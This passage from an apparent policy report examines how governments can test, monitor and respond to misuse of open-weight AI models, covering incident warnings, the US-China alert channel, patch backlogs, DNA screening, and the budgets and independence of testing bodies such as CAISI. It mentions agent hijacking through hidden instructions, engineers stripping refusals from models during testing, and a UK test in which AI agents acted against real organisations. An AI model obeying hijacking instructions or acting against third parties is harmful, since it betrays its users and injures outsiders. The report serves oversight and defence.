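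For open models, these reports from victims are likely to be more useful than reports from developers. A government could add a few questions about signs of automation and require victims to keep their logs until investigators have copied them. It could also require hosts to report serious misuse they discover, since a host may know about an attack long before the developer does.

### Warning other targets and limiting the damage

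Other potential victims need to know which flaw the attacker is using, which software versions have it, how to recognise an attack and what to do. A warning can contain all of this without naming the model, so officials shouldn't wait to identify the model before issuing one. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, September 2026) reported an attack that would have ended well before even a 24-hour reporting deadline.

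Security companies already share warnings. Unit 42 gave its findings to the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group whose members use such information to update their products. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a US AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). As the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes it, banks, utilities and other infrastructure companies would report AI-enabled attacks and flaws they found, and the centre would alert the others so they could fix their own systems. The Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the National Cyber Director would help run it. IFP estimates that CAISI would need a much larger budget to help set up the centre and analyse its threat reports.

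The centre would suit open models because it would get its information from the companies under attack and wouldn't depend on a developer's logs. It would still need analysts who could check reports quickly, because companies would soon ignore its alerts if it passed on every suspected AI attack.

Authorities can limit the damage without access to the attacker's copy of the model. They can block the attacker's servers, have victims reset stolen passwords, disconnect affected machines and ask a messaging service to close the account the attacker uses to control an agent. On 26 August, the US Justice Department seized web domains used by a Chinese hacking contractor that had been active since 2018. Lee explains that this was possible because machines in the contractor's scanning network reported to central domains. An attacker with a private model could start again on new servers, but would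 have to rebuild part of the operation and might make a mistake in the process.

### The US-China incident channel

A warning from China, whose companies publish the strongest open models, could help other governments. On 20 September 2026, after talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the US had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). Both governments confirmed within a week that they would set up a channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical, though the White House refers to "super intelligence" and China refers to AI.

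Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident. By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the US-China channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). EconoTimes also reports Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

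Bessent described a way for the US and China to notify each other of serious incidents involving their own models. This could work for a closed model that escapes from a test, because the developer is likely to find out first. It suits open models less well, because if someone in a third country misuses Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot and the Chinese government may not know until the victim's government tells them. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists the approach to open-source models among the issues the two countries still need to address.

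Mistrust makes it difficult to extend the channel to warnings before an open model's release, because each side would have to tell a rival about its newest technology. Experts interviewed for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) saw more room for cooperation on shared weaknesses, such as those in cybersecurity. But China has little reason to report attacks by hackers who work for it.

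### Early access for defenders

Some defences work whichever model an attacker uses. For example, software companies can fix flaws before criminals find them if they get a capable model first. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 for this purpose. The US government was not well prepared. IFP says that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect US infrastructure, still had no access weeks after the release.

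The developer of an open model can also give defenders a head start. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and at first gave it only to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Z.ai also launched a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws. It released the weights on 4 September, giving the partners a three-week head start.

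Closed models can give defenders more time to prepare before an equally capable open-weight model is released. Claude Mythos 5 came out about five months before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched it in UK AISI's hacking tests. Defenders with access to Mythos 5 could use those months to find software flaws, but this helped only if someone fixed the flaws and users installed the fixes.

### Where repair falls behind

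Finding software flaws has become much faster than fixing them. Organisations had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has hardly changed, at about 1.4%, so the number exploited has roughly doubled to about 1,400.

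Large companies can fix flaws at this scale. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October, more than in any full year before 2026, according to Krebs on Security. Elsewhere, the backlog is severe. In November, *Infosecurity Magazine* reported that a VulnCheck review of Anthropic's public list of AI-found flaws counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the flaws in that count had a fix. Some of the reports may have been recent, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who have to check each report, write a fix and make sure it doesn't break anything else.

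A government can pay for more maintainers and for AI tools that draft and test fixes. It can also ask organisations that find flaws to send a proposed fix with each report, and to start with software exposed to the internet.

Installing existing fixes would prevent many attacks. The Zhuhai hacker's agent looked for published flaws with ready-made attack code, and fixed versions of n8n were already available. Delaying updates is now riskier, because a model like GLM-5.3 can turn a published fix into a working attack. Hospitals and power companies often can't update immediately, since they have to test the change or wait for a planned shutdown. They need other protection in the meantime, such as disconnecting vulnerable equipment from the internet.

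### Screening DNA orders

Biology has a similar defence that doesn't depend on the model. Someone who wants to build a virus from a digital design normally needs DNA. An AI model can advise them but can't supply the DNA, which specialised companies make to order. These companies can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

Screening DNA orders works only if nearly all suppliers do it. The UK's 2024 guidance is voluntary, and the US framework from the same year applied to buyers with federal research funding. A customer rejected by one company could try another, split an order between several, or buy a machine that makes short pieces of DNA. Microsoft scientists also reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI protein-design tools could rewrite known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. Updated software caught about 97% of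 the versions most likely to work.

Governments could close most of these gaps with a legal duty to screen orders, a shared record of rejected orders and the same rules for machine makers. These measures would help against misuse of any model, including copies already on private computers.

### Whether resilience can replace control

Some people conclude that governments should concentrate on such defences. Truth on the Market's *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* argues that AI resembles malware more than uranium, and that managing it will be more like preventing fraud than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The strongest evidence for this view is that the successful defences have been ordinary. A login requirement stopped the Zhuhai hacker's agent, and it would have worked equally well against a closed model, a stolen one or a human.

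The article also relies on monitoring the cloud services and programming interfaces through which people use models. Someone running a private copy bypasses both, so defenders have to rely more on protecting the targets themselves.

Resilience works best when victims can recover quickly. A bank can refund stolen money and a company can restore its files from a backup, but nobody can make personnel records secret again once a foreign intelligence service has them. A new disease could spread faster than any response. The international target for developing a vaccine against a new threat is 100 days. In that time, an outbreak that starts with 100 cases and doubles every week would reach about two million. Better hospitals and faster vaccines would save many lives, but they couldn't undo most of the harm.

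Governments should therefore rely less on resilience against biological weapons than against hacking, and do more to prevent the release of models that would help people build such weapons. Even defences against hacking take time to build. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build their capacity before the danger is unmistakable, because new institutions take years to develop. Reducing the backlog of unfixed flaws, for example, requires training maintainers and replacing old equipment, which would take several years even with more funding in 2026, while the next open model may match today's best closed ones within months.

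## Staff, money and shared testing between countries

A government that can afford the chips to test open models may still struggle to hire specialists, because it competes for them with the companies whose models it tests. CAISI, the US testing centre, has only 20 to 30 full-time employees, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration.

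### Budgets and headcounts

CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal 2026, which ended in September. According to IFP, Congress provided up to $10 million, and the other $5 million was one year's share of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. The spending agreement, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, set aside at least $55 million for AI work at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, so most of that money went to other AI projects.

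UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. This fits UK AISI's own figures of a £66 million annual budget (about $88 million) and more than 100 technical staff.

The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff. Its testing capacity is smaller than that number suggests, because the office also promotes AI research and innovation, and only one of its units specialises in safety. In 2025 the office offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

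| Body | Annual funding | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About $15 million (fiscal 2026) | 20–30 |
| UK AISI | About $88 million | More than 100 technical staff |
| AI Office | Part of a larger Commission budget | More than 125, most of them not testers |

Some comparisons show a wider gap because they add up several years of funding. The America First Policy Institute compares more than $330 million for UK AISI with $30 million for CAISI, counting all commitments since each institute began. By the same measure, commitments total $39 million for Singapore's institute and $36 million for Canada's.

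IFP estimates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it gave its testing centre, CAISI, the same share of government spending as the UK gives its own. That looks too high. US federal spending is roughly four times UK government spending, so an equal share would be closer to $350 million. That is still more than 20 times CAISI's 2026 funding.

### The 2027 budget

The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise CAISI's funding to $27 million, by IFP's count. The extra $16 million would pay for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. In June, the director of NIST's budget office and a colleague put the total at $28 million (Gates and Szakal 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The difference is probably a $947,000 inflation adjustment for AI work, listed in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*.

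The submission also asks for 34 new AI posts. If they all went to CAISI, its staff would more than double. But the request would cut NIST's biotechnology programme by $20.4 million and its cybersecurity programme by $4.5 million, leaving both with less money to help CAISI test for dangers in those fields.

Congress normally funds a programme through two laws. The first authorises the programme and suggests how much it may receive, and the second, an appropriations law, provides the money. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) is a bill of the first kind and would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed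 an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment. According to Transformer, the House Appropriations Committee had set a ceiling of $20 million, and a procedural rule stops such bills from exceeding that ceiling.

Congress had still not settled NIST's funding for fiscal year 2027 by late November. The House Appropriations Committee's bill, *H.R. 8845* (2026), reached the full House in May and would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, slightly less than the president requested. Senate appropriators did not publish their draft until 12 November (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). Negotiations continued under a temporary funding law due to expire on 11 December (Stand Up for Science Foundation, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*).

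Temporary funding laws usually keep agencies' funding at the previous year's level. But CAISI's loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so the centre may have started fiscal 2027 with less money than the year before.

The administration could make up some of the difference without Congress. IFP suggests moving money within NIST's research budget or using a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses. Other agencies could also pay CAISI to test models for them. The proposed EPIC Act would create a foundation that could accept donations from companies and charities for NIST's work. The donations would fund fellowships and partnerships, but some could come from the companies whose models CAISI tests, so the foundation would need rules to keep donors out of decisions about testing.

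### Three estimates of the cost

Outside groups have estimated how much CAISI would need, but their estimates cover different jobs. IFP costed the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives to CAISI. In IFP's limited version, CAISI would run basic tests and write basic standards. In the full version, it would carry out every task, including helping to set up the centre for sharing reports of AI-enabled attacks.

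The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger body that would also do safety research and warn the president directly about urgent threats. Its cost estimate includes a highly secure computing facility. Just Security suggests $60 million a year for regular testing, including of Chinese models, but gives no breakdown.

| Estimate | Cost per year | Set-up cost | Scope |
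|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, limited | $26 million | None given | Basic tests and standards |
| IFP, full | $84 million | None given | All of CAISI's tasks under the AI Action Plan |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million | $155–275 million | Testing, research, emergency warnings and a secure facility |
| Just Security | $60 million | None given | Regular testing |

The president's request would pay for roughly the limited version. IFP points out that officials prepared the request before models' hacking ability jumped in April 2026.

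The America First Policy Institute recommends $50–100 million a year, so groups with quite different politics agree that CAISI needs several times its 2026 budget. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent calculations would be, because they all want a bigger CAISI and IFP based its figures partly on the size of existing bodies such as UK AISI.

### What $84 million would buy

IFP's full version has four main areas of work, which together cost $52 million. IFP assumes that each post costs about $350,000 a year, made up of a $195,200 salary plus benefits and other costs. Dividing the cost of each area by that amount gives the approximate number of posts:

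| Work | Cost | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running tests | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | 149 (before rounding) |

The 39 people who monitor AI and run tests would outnumber CAISI's entire staff in 2026. They would have to cover closed models as well as open ones, try different set-ups to see the most each model can do, and read long transcripts to find out why a model failed. They would also help intelligence agencies follow foreign AI projects.

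IFP expects CAISI to need fewer test developers after the first few years, because a finished test can run for many years without major changes. That is probably too optimistic for hacking tests, since UK AISI had to build new simulated networks in 2026. CAISI should plan to keep most of its test developers.

The remaining $32 million would pay for support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing. IFP sets computing at 8% of staff costs and overheads, or about $5.7 million a year.

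That is more than enough to host even the largest open models. At $4 per accelerator per hour, it would pay for 163 Nvidia H200s all year, enough to run ten copies of Kimi K3.

Fine-tuning would use up the money much faster. Fully fine-tuning a model of this size on 318 H200s costs about $30,500 a day, so the allowance would cover six month-long tests. With the limited budget, CAISI would have about $1.8 million for computing, and one such test would take half of it. CAISI could use cheaper fine-tuning methods for most models and reserve full fine-tuning for the few of greatest concern.

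Rented machines are also unsuitable for classified test questions. In 2025, US Central Command, which runs military operations in the Middle East, acquired 28 Nvidia H100s for classified work. Its chief data officer knew of no one else in the Defense Department with as much computing on a classified network, according to the America First Policy Institute. Based on their listed memory, those 28 chips can hold only one copy of Kimi K3.

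The Federation of American Scientists proposes a secure cluster of 128 to 512 accelerators. If each accelerator had as much memory as an H200, even the smallest cluster could hold eight copies of Kimi K3, but only one in the upper half of the range could fully fine-tune it. Much of the security is meant to stop foreign governments from stealing a closed model's weights. An open model's weights don't need that protection after release, so a government that tested only published models could build something simpler. It would still have to protect classified questions and any version of a model that its staff had made more dangerous.

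### The people a testing body needs

Few people can do more than one or two of the jobs involved in testing open models. A testing body needs:

- Machine-learning engineers, who get a new model running, remove its refusals and train it further.
- Security researchers, who build simulated networks, check attacks and help investigate real ones.
- Biologists and chemists, some with security clearance, who can judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon.
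- Statisticians, who work out how many runs a test needs and whether a difference between two models means anything.
- Analysts who follow new releases, including people who read Chinese.
- Lawyers, who know what officials can demand from a developer or host.
- Managers and buyers, who can rent chips and hire contractors within days.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests a staff of 40–60% technical researchers and 25–35% security specialists, with the rest in policy and support. It expects 80 to 150 technical staff in total. A body that also enforces the law, as the AI Office does, needs more lawyers and investigators than CAISI.

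### Pay and slow hiring

In 2025, the main US federal pay scale went up to $195,200, and the scale for senior officials went up to $250,600. The median software engineer at a leading AI company earned more than $500,000, according to the America First Policy Institute. Agencies can add bonuses, but an employee on the main scale normally can't receive more than $250,600 in total. The government's personnel office can approve higher pay for a few critical positions.

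The House bill would let CAISI hire up to 15 experts outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the vice president, about $290,000. That would help fill a few senior posts but cover only about a tenth of the 149 posts in IFP's full version. Roll Call reported that Obernolte also proposed removing the limit of 15 but withdrew that amendment too.

Ordinary federal hiring is slow because agencies must follow detailed rules on ranking and interviewing candidates. Agencies can skip most of these steps for technical AI jobs under an authority that lasts through 2028. The America First Policy Institute says this makes selecting candidates easier, but that attracting suitable ones is a bigger problem.

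The best evidence that a government can attract technical staff comes from the UK. UK AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, well above normal civil service pay but far below what AI companies offer, and still built a team of more than 100. It also had more money and computing power than CAISI, so it is hard to tell how much the salaries helped. Some people will accept lower pay for work they consider important. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning its models, and Transformer describes the centre's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington.

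Job security matters too, particularly to someone giving up a large salary. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job, which may discourage other applicants from the industry.

### Secondments and conflicts of interest

Governments can also borrow staff from other employers. One US programme lets agencies take on people from universities and nonprofits for a limited time and share the cost with their employers. A Defense Department programme does the same with private companies, and the America First Policy Institute wants Congress to extend it to AI jobs in other agencies.

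The US Tech Force, launched in December 2025, recruits groups of 1,000 technical fellows for one or two years. It received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. This shows that many people would consider working in government for a short time, but it doesn't measure how many of them could test a frontier model.

The disadvantage of short terms is turnover. If all 39 people on IFP's monitoring team served two-year terms, CAISI would have to replace about 20 a year. Permanent staff should therefore maintain the tests and keep the records, while fellows bring recent experience from industry.

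Many experts own shares in AI companies, and federal rules can require them to sell before they work on matters that affect those companies. The America First Policy Institute lists this as one reason people hesitate to join the government. Full-time officials can often postpone the tax on such a sale, however. The institute proposes a reserve of specialists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs.

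That would bring in people who won't resign from a company, but it would leave the conflict of interest in place. An engineer from a closed-model company might gain if CAISI found a rival open model dangerous, and one from a company that hosts the model might gain if CAISI found it safe. Neither should decide a report's conclusions, but they could build test software or help get a model running if permanent staff check their work and the report lists their employers.

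### The international measurement network

Most countries will never have an institute the size of UK AISI. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US share test methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as Just Security notes. China isn't a member. The network has no power over developers, so each government has to act on test results under its own laws.

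The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when it started in November 2024. For its first joint exercise, the US, UK and Singapore tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. An open-weight model suits joint testing because every institute can run the same weights. The exercise showed that small differences in method can change the results, so partners have to agree on prompts, settings and scoring before they compare results.

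Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. Smaller members can contribute a lot to the language tests, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Swahili, and a large institute may have nobody who can judge the answer. These tests mainly help the businesses and public services that use the model as published, with its refusals intact.

A Just Security article proposes that close partners routinely test important models together, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. It argues that China would find it harder to dismiss results from several governments as American protectionism. The article also proposes including countries outside the network, such as India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan.

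### What countries can share

Countries would save little by sharing the work of running tests, because a run with an open model costs around $50. Kimi K3 completed UK AISI's simulated attack in one of ten runs, which left a plausible range of 0.3–45% for its true success rate. Five successes in 50 runs would have narrowed that range to about 3–22%, and a single institute can afford 50 runs. Countries would save much more by sharing the tests themselves, which take specialists months to build. For example, one country could develop hacking tests while another studied biology and a third looked for modified copies of models.

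Some material is easier to share than the rest:

| Material | Who can have it |
|---|---|
| Published weights | Everyone; partners can check that their files are identical |
| Test software and results | Most partners, but private questions could leak into training data |
| An unreleased model | Only institutes the developer has agreed to |
| Classified questions | Only governments with a suitable security agreement |
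| Unfixed software flaws and deliberately weakened models | Only partners that need them for their work |

A government that holds classified test questions can test an open-weight model itself and tell its partners only the result. The questions would stay in the country, but the partners would have to trust a test they couldn't inspect.

The U.S. House bill would let CAISI share information and exchange staff with similar institutes, except those in countries such as China and Russia. It would also bar CAISI from publishing information from a developer without the developer's consent, and forbid US authorities to use that information to regulate the developer. These limits would mostly affect tests before release, when CAISI depends on the developer for access. They don't seem to cover what CAISI learns from weights that anyone can download.

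A small government could take part in shared testing with about five specialists. They would cost $1.75 million a year at IFP's rate, which reflects American salaries. Renting chips to test twelve models the size of Kimi K3 for a week each would add about $129,000. The team could run its partners' tests, repeat the most important ones in its own languages, and explain the results to local hospitals, banks and power companies.

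A government with its own team would also depend less on its partners' decisions about what and when to publish. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do with them, according to a Just Security article by someone who worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department. DeepSeek had already published the weights, so any country with the same tests and a few engineers could have produced its own results in the meantime.

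## The testing body's mandate and independence

By mid-2026 CAISI could test a new open model within weeks of its release, but no law required anyone in the government or at an AI company to act on its findings. In June, the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, apparently only days after CAISI had tested them. Transformer reported that the test had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

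A testing body without legal powers can still have influence if it publishes its findings, since companies, journalists and lawmakers can then use them. CAISI's history shows how easily other officials can take that influence away.

### CAISI in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute, it tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of the model's release, but Commerce Department leaders held the results for months. METR, an outside group, published its *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) on 5 March, about six weeks after the release, and found that the model performed as well on METR's tasks as the best models of seven months earlier. CAISI did not publish its first report on DeepSeek's models until 30 September.

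On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the center's tasks included making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified tests for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and looking for backdoors in foreign models. It would also be the industry's main contact in government and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. These jobs conflict when a test finds that an American product is dangerous. Because Lutnick set the mission by announcement, a later secretary could change it the same way.

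In April 2026, the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Mitchell (2026) reported the change of plan for the centre's leadership in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

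In May, under Burns's successor, Chris Fall, CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release, and it had renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The same month, the Commerce Department removed a description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

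On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order that led to the voluntary review of frontier models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for a classified process to measure models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order only requires the lead agencies to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, and doesn't mention CAISI itself.

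A week later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

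The halt had exceptions. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The joint report with UK AISI on Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, and a report on GLM-5.3 in September. All three models are Chinese and open-weight. This fits the administration's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. The centre's releases listed by NIST since the halt include general guidance, such as a draft on measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities, but no assessment of an American model.

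Fall resigned within about three months of Burns's removal, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted CAISI's leaders closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions.

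On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two anonymous former officials, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. It also said CAISI had stopped publishing its research, which is too broad given the centre's reports on Chinese models.

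Some people told the Associated Press that the move could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. It might also make senior officials pay more attention to test results than they did in June. But critics feared that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The plan gives them some reason for concern, since Cairncross, who helped stop the reports, would supervise the people who produce them.

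### The arguments over secrecy

Officials had security reasons for the halt. They were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A detailed report could help a criminal choose a model and learn which attacks it is good at. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) also gives a reason to classify the tests themselves: they could show an adversary which exploits the government can detect.

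Hickok nevertheless opposes the order because it gives outsiders no way to check the NSA's decisions. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. Journalists and researchers can't get the criteria or the results through freedom-of-information requests. Nobody outside the process would know if the NSA treated two similar models differently.

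Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked for less secrecy without opposing the NSA's role. In a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, Budd (2026) supported the administration's security aims and praised the agency's expertise, but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. In August, members of Congress also began asking why the reports had stopped.

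CAISI could meet both concerns by publishing scores and general conclusions while withholding classified questions, working exploits and details of unfixed flaws. The Kimi K3 report already does this, giving the model's results on ExploitBench and The Last Ones without explaining how to repeat the attacks. Biology may require more secrecy, since even naming the step a model helps with could be useful to someone building a weapon.

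Ending the halt would not guarantee publication. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency either.

### Why publication matters more for open models

When CAISI finds a weakness in a closed model, it can tell the developer privately and leave the repair to the company. With an open model, CAISI doesn't know whom to tell, because nobody has a complete list of who has copies. Many of those who need a warning don't even use the model. A hospital might have to protect itself against an attacker who uses it, and a volunteer who maintains a program might have to release a fix sooner. A public report is the only practical way to reach all of them.

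Businesses that run a model also need to know its weaknesses. In its GLM-5.2 report, for example, CAISI wrote that the model seemed better than other Chinese open models at resisting agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions make an AI agent act against its user. A company can use this finding when deciding whether to give the model access to its email. Most businesses couldn't run such a test themselves.

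Keeping test results secret also achieves less once the weights are public, because a criminal can download the model and try it. Withholding a score on a public test mainly keeps it from people who don't have the time or skill to run the test. The government has a stronger reason to delay a report before the model is released, particularly if defenders are still fixing flaws the model found. But the delay should end by the time the weights come out.

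These arguments apply equally to American open models. A company that downloads Amazon's Ergo needs an independent assessment as much as one that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro, yet the AI Action Plan's instruction to publish covers only Chinese models. Publishing only on foreign models also makes it easier for China to dismiss the reports as protectionism.

### The British and European arrangements

UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it has more influence than CAISI. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps protect British organisations from cyberattacks. Transformer noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported some privately, in which case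 outsiders can't credit it for them.

UK AISI also publishes findings that reflect badly on itself. In 2026, it disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its own hacking tests. But its independence depends largely on ministers' restraint, because no statute guarantees its right to publish. A prime minister who disliked its reports could try to stop them as the White House did. Its coverage has also been discretionary. According to Just Security, its published evaluations covered only American systems until 2026.

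The EU's AI Office has a clearer route from a test to a decision, because the same institution, the European Commission, can evaluate a model, restrict it and fine its developer. If a test reveals a serious risk, staff don't have to persuade another department to act. But the Commission also promotes European AI and negotiates trade with the US, so its leaders may have political reasons to treat a company leniently or harshly.

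A testing body that can punish developers may get less voluntary cooperation from them. This is a good argument for separating testing from enforcement when testers need access to an unreleased model, but a much weaker one when the weights are published, because testers can download them without the developer's cooperation.

### Options for reform

The main American proposals would change who directs the testers, who does the tests or who chooses the auditors.

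| Proposal | Money | Main change | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute for CAISI | $20 million a year | Congress defines the centre's duties | Companies can still ignore its findings |
| Move out of NIST | $100 million for CAISI in a draft bill | CAISI gets a larger role and a different place in government | The president still controls its leaders |
| Licensed private auditors | Part of the same draft bill, with developers presumably paying the auditors | Frontier companies must have an auditor | They needn't follow its recommendations |
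| Independent clearinghouse | Opt-in fees from industry | A neutral body assigns the auditors | Developers can decline to join |

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee approved in June, would write CAISI's existing work into law, making it harder for a later administration to abolish the centre or quietly drop its duties. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects the act to let CAISI do slightly more of its current work and do it slightly better.

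A statute can't fully protect CAISI from the president. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, including *Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. A fixed term might therefore not protect a director like Burns from dismissal. A duty to publish would be easier to enforce, because Congress can see whether a report has appeared. The law could require CAISI to publish an unclassified summary within, say, 14 days of an open model's release and explain any omissions to Congress in writing.

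The law could also set duties that apply after the first test. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, argue for continuing evaluation with a legal basis instead of occasional technical tests. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency might have to warn hospitals and utilities when an open model scores above a set level, and CAISI might have to retest the model when better fine-tuning methods appear. Neither duty would require developers to get a licence before publishing weights.

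The draft Great American AI Act would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Some lawmakers have considered the departments of Energy, War or State instead, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting growth may conflict with safety. The Energy Department has national security experience and supercomputers. Moving CAISI to a military department might improve its access to classified knowledge, but would probably make it harder to publish its work. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* recommends a federally funded research centre that could recruit more like a company, though the centre would still rely on government money.

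Under the same draft act, CAISI would license private organisations to audit frontier developers. This would add staff without putting them on the federal pay scale. But developers who choose their own auditors might avoid rigorous ones, as the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group quoted in NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem*, warned.

The clearinghouse would set minimum standards for auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each one. This is meant to let auditors report bad news without worrying about losing the client to a more lenient competitor.

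The White House accord of September 2026 could lead to a weaker arrangement. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the president's AI task force, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Since the accord doesn't include Moonshot, Z.ai or Amazon, companies that sell closed models could write the standards for open models that compete with them. The government would therefore need to approve the standards itself.

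### Paying to audit a foreign open model

Private auditing normally relies on the developer to pay and cooperate. Moonshot has no reason to join an American fee scheme, and a university that publishes a model for free may have no revenue to pay the fees.

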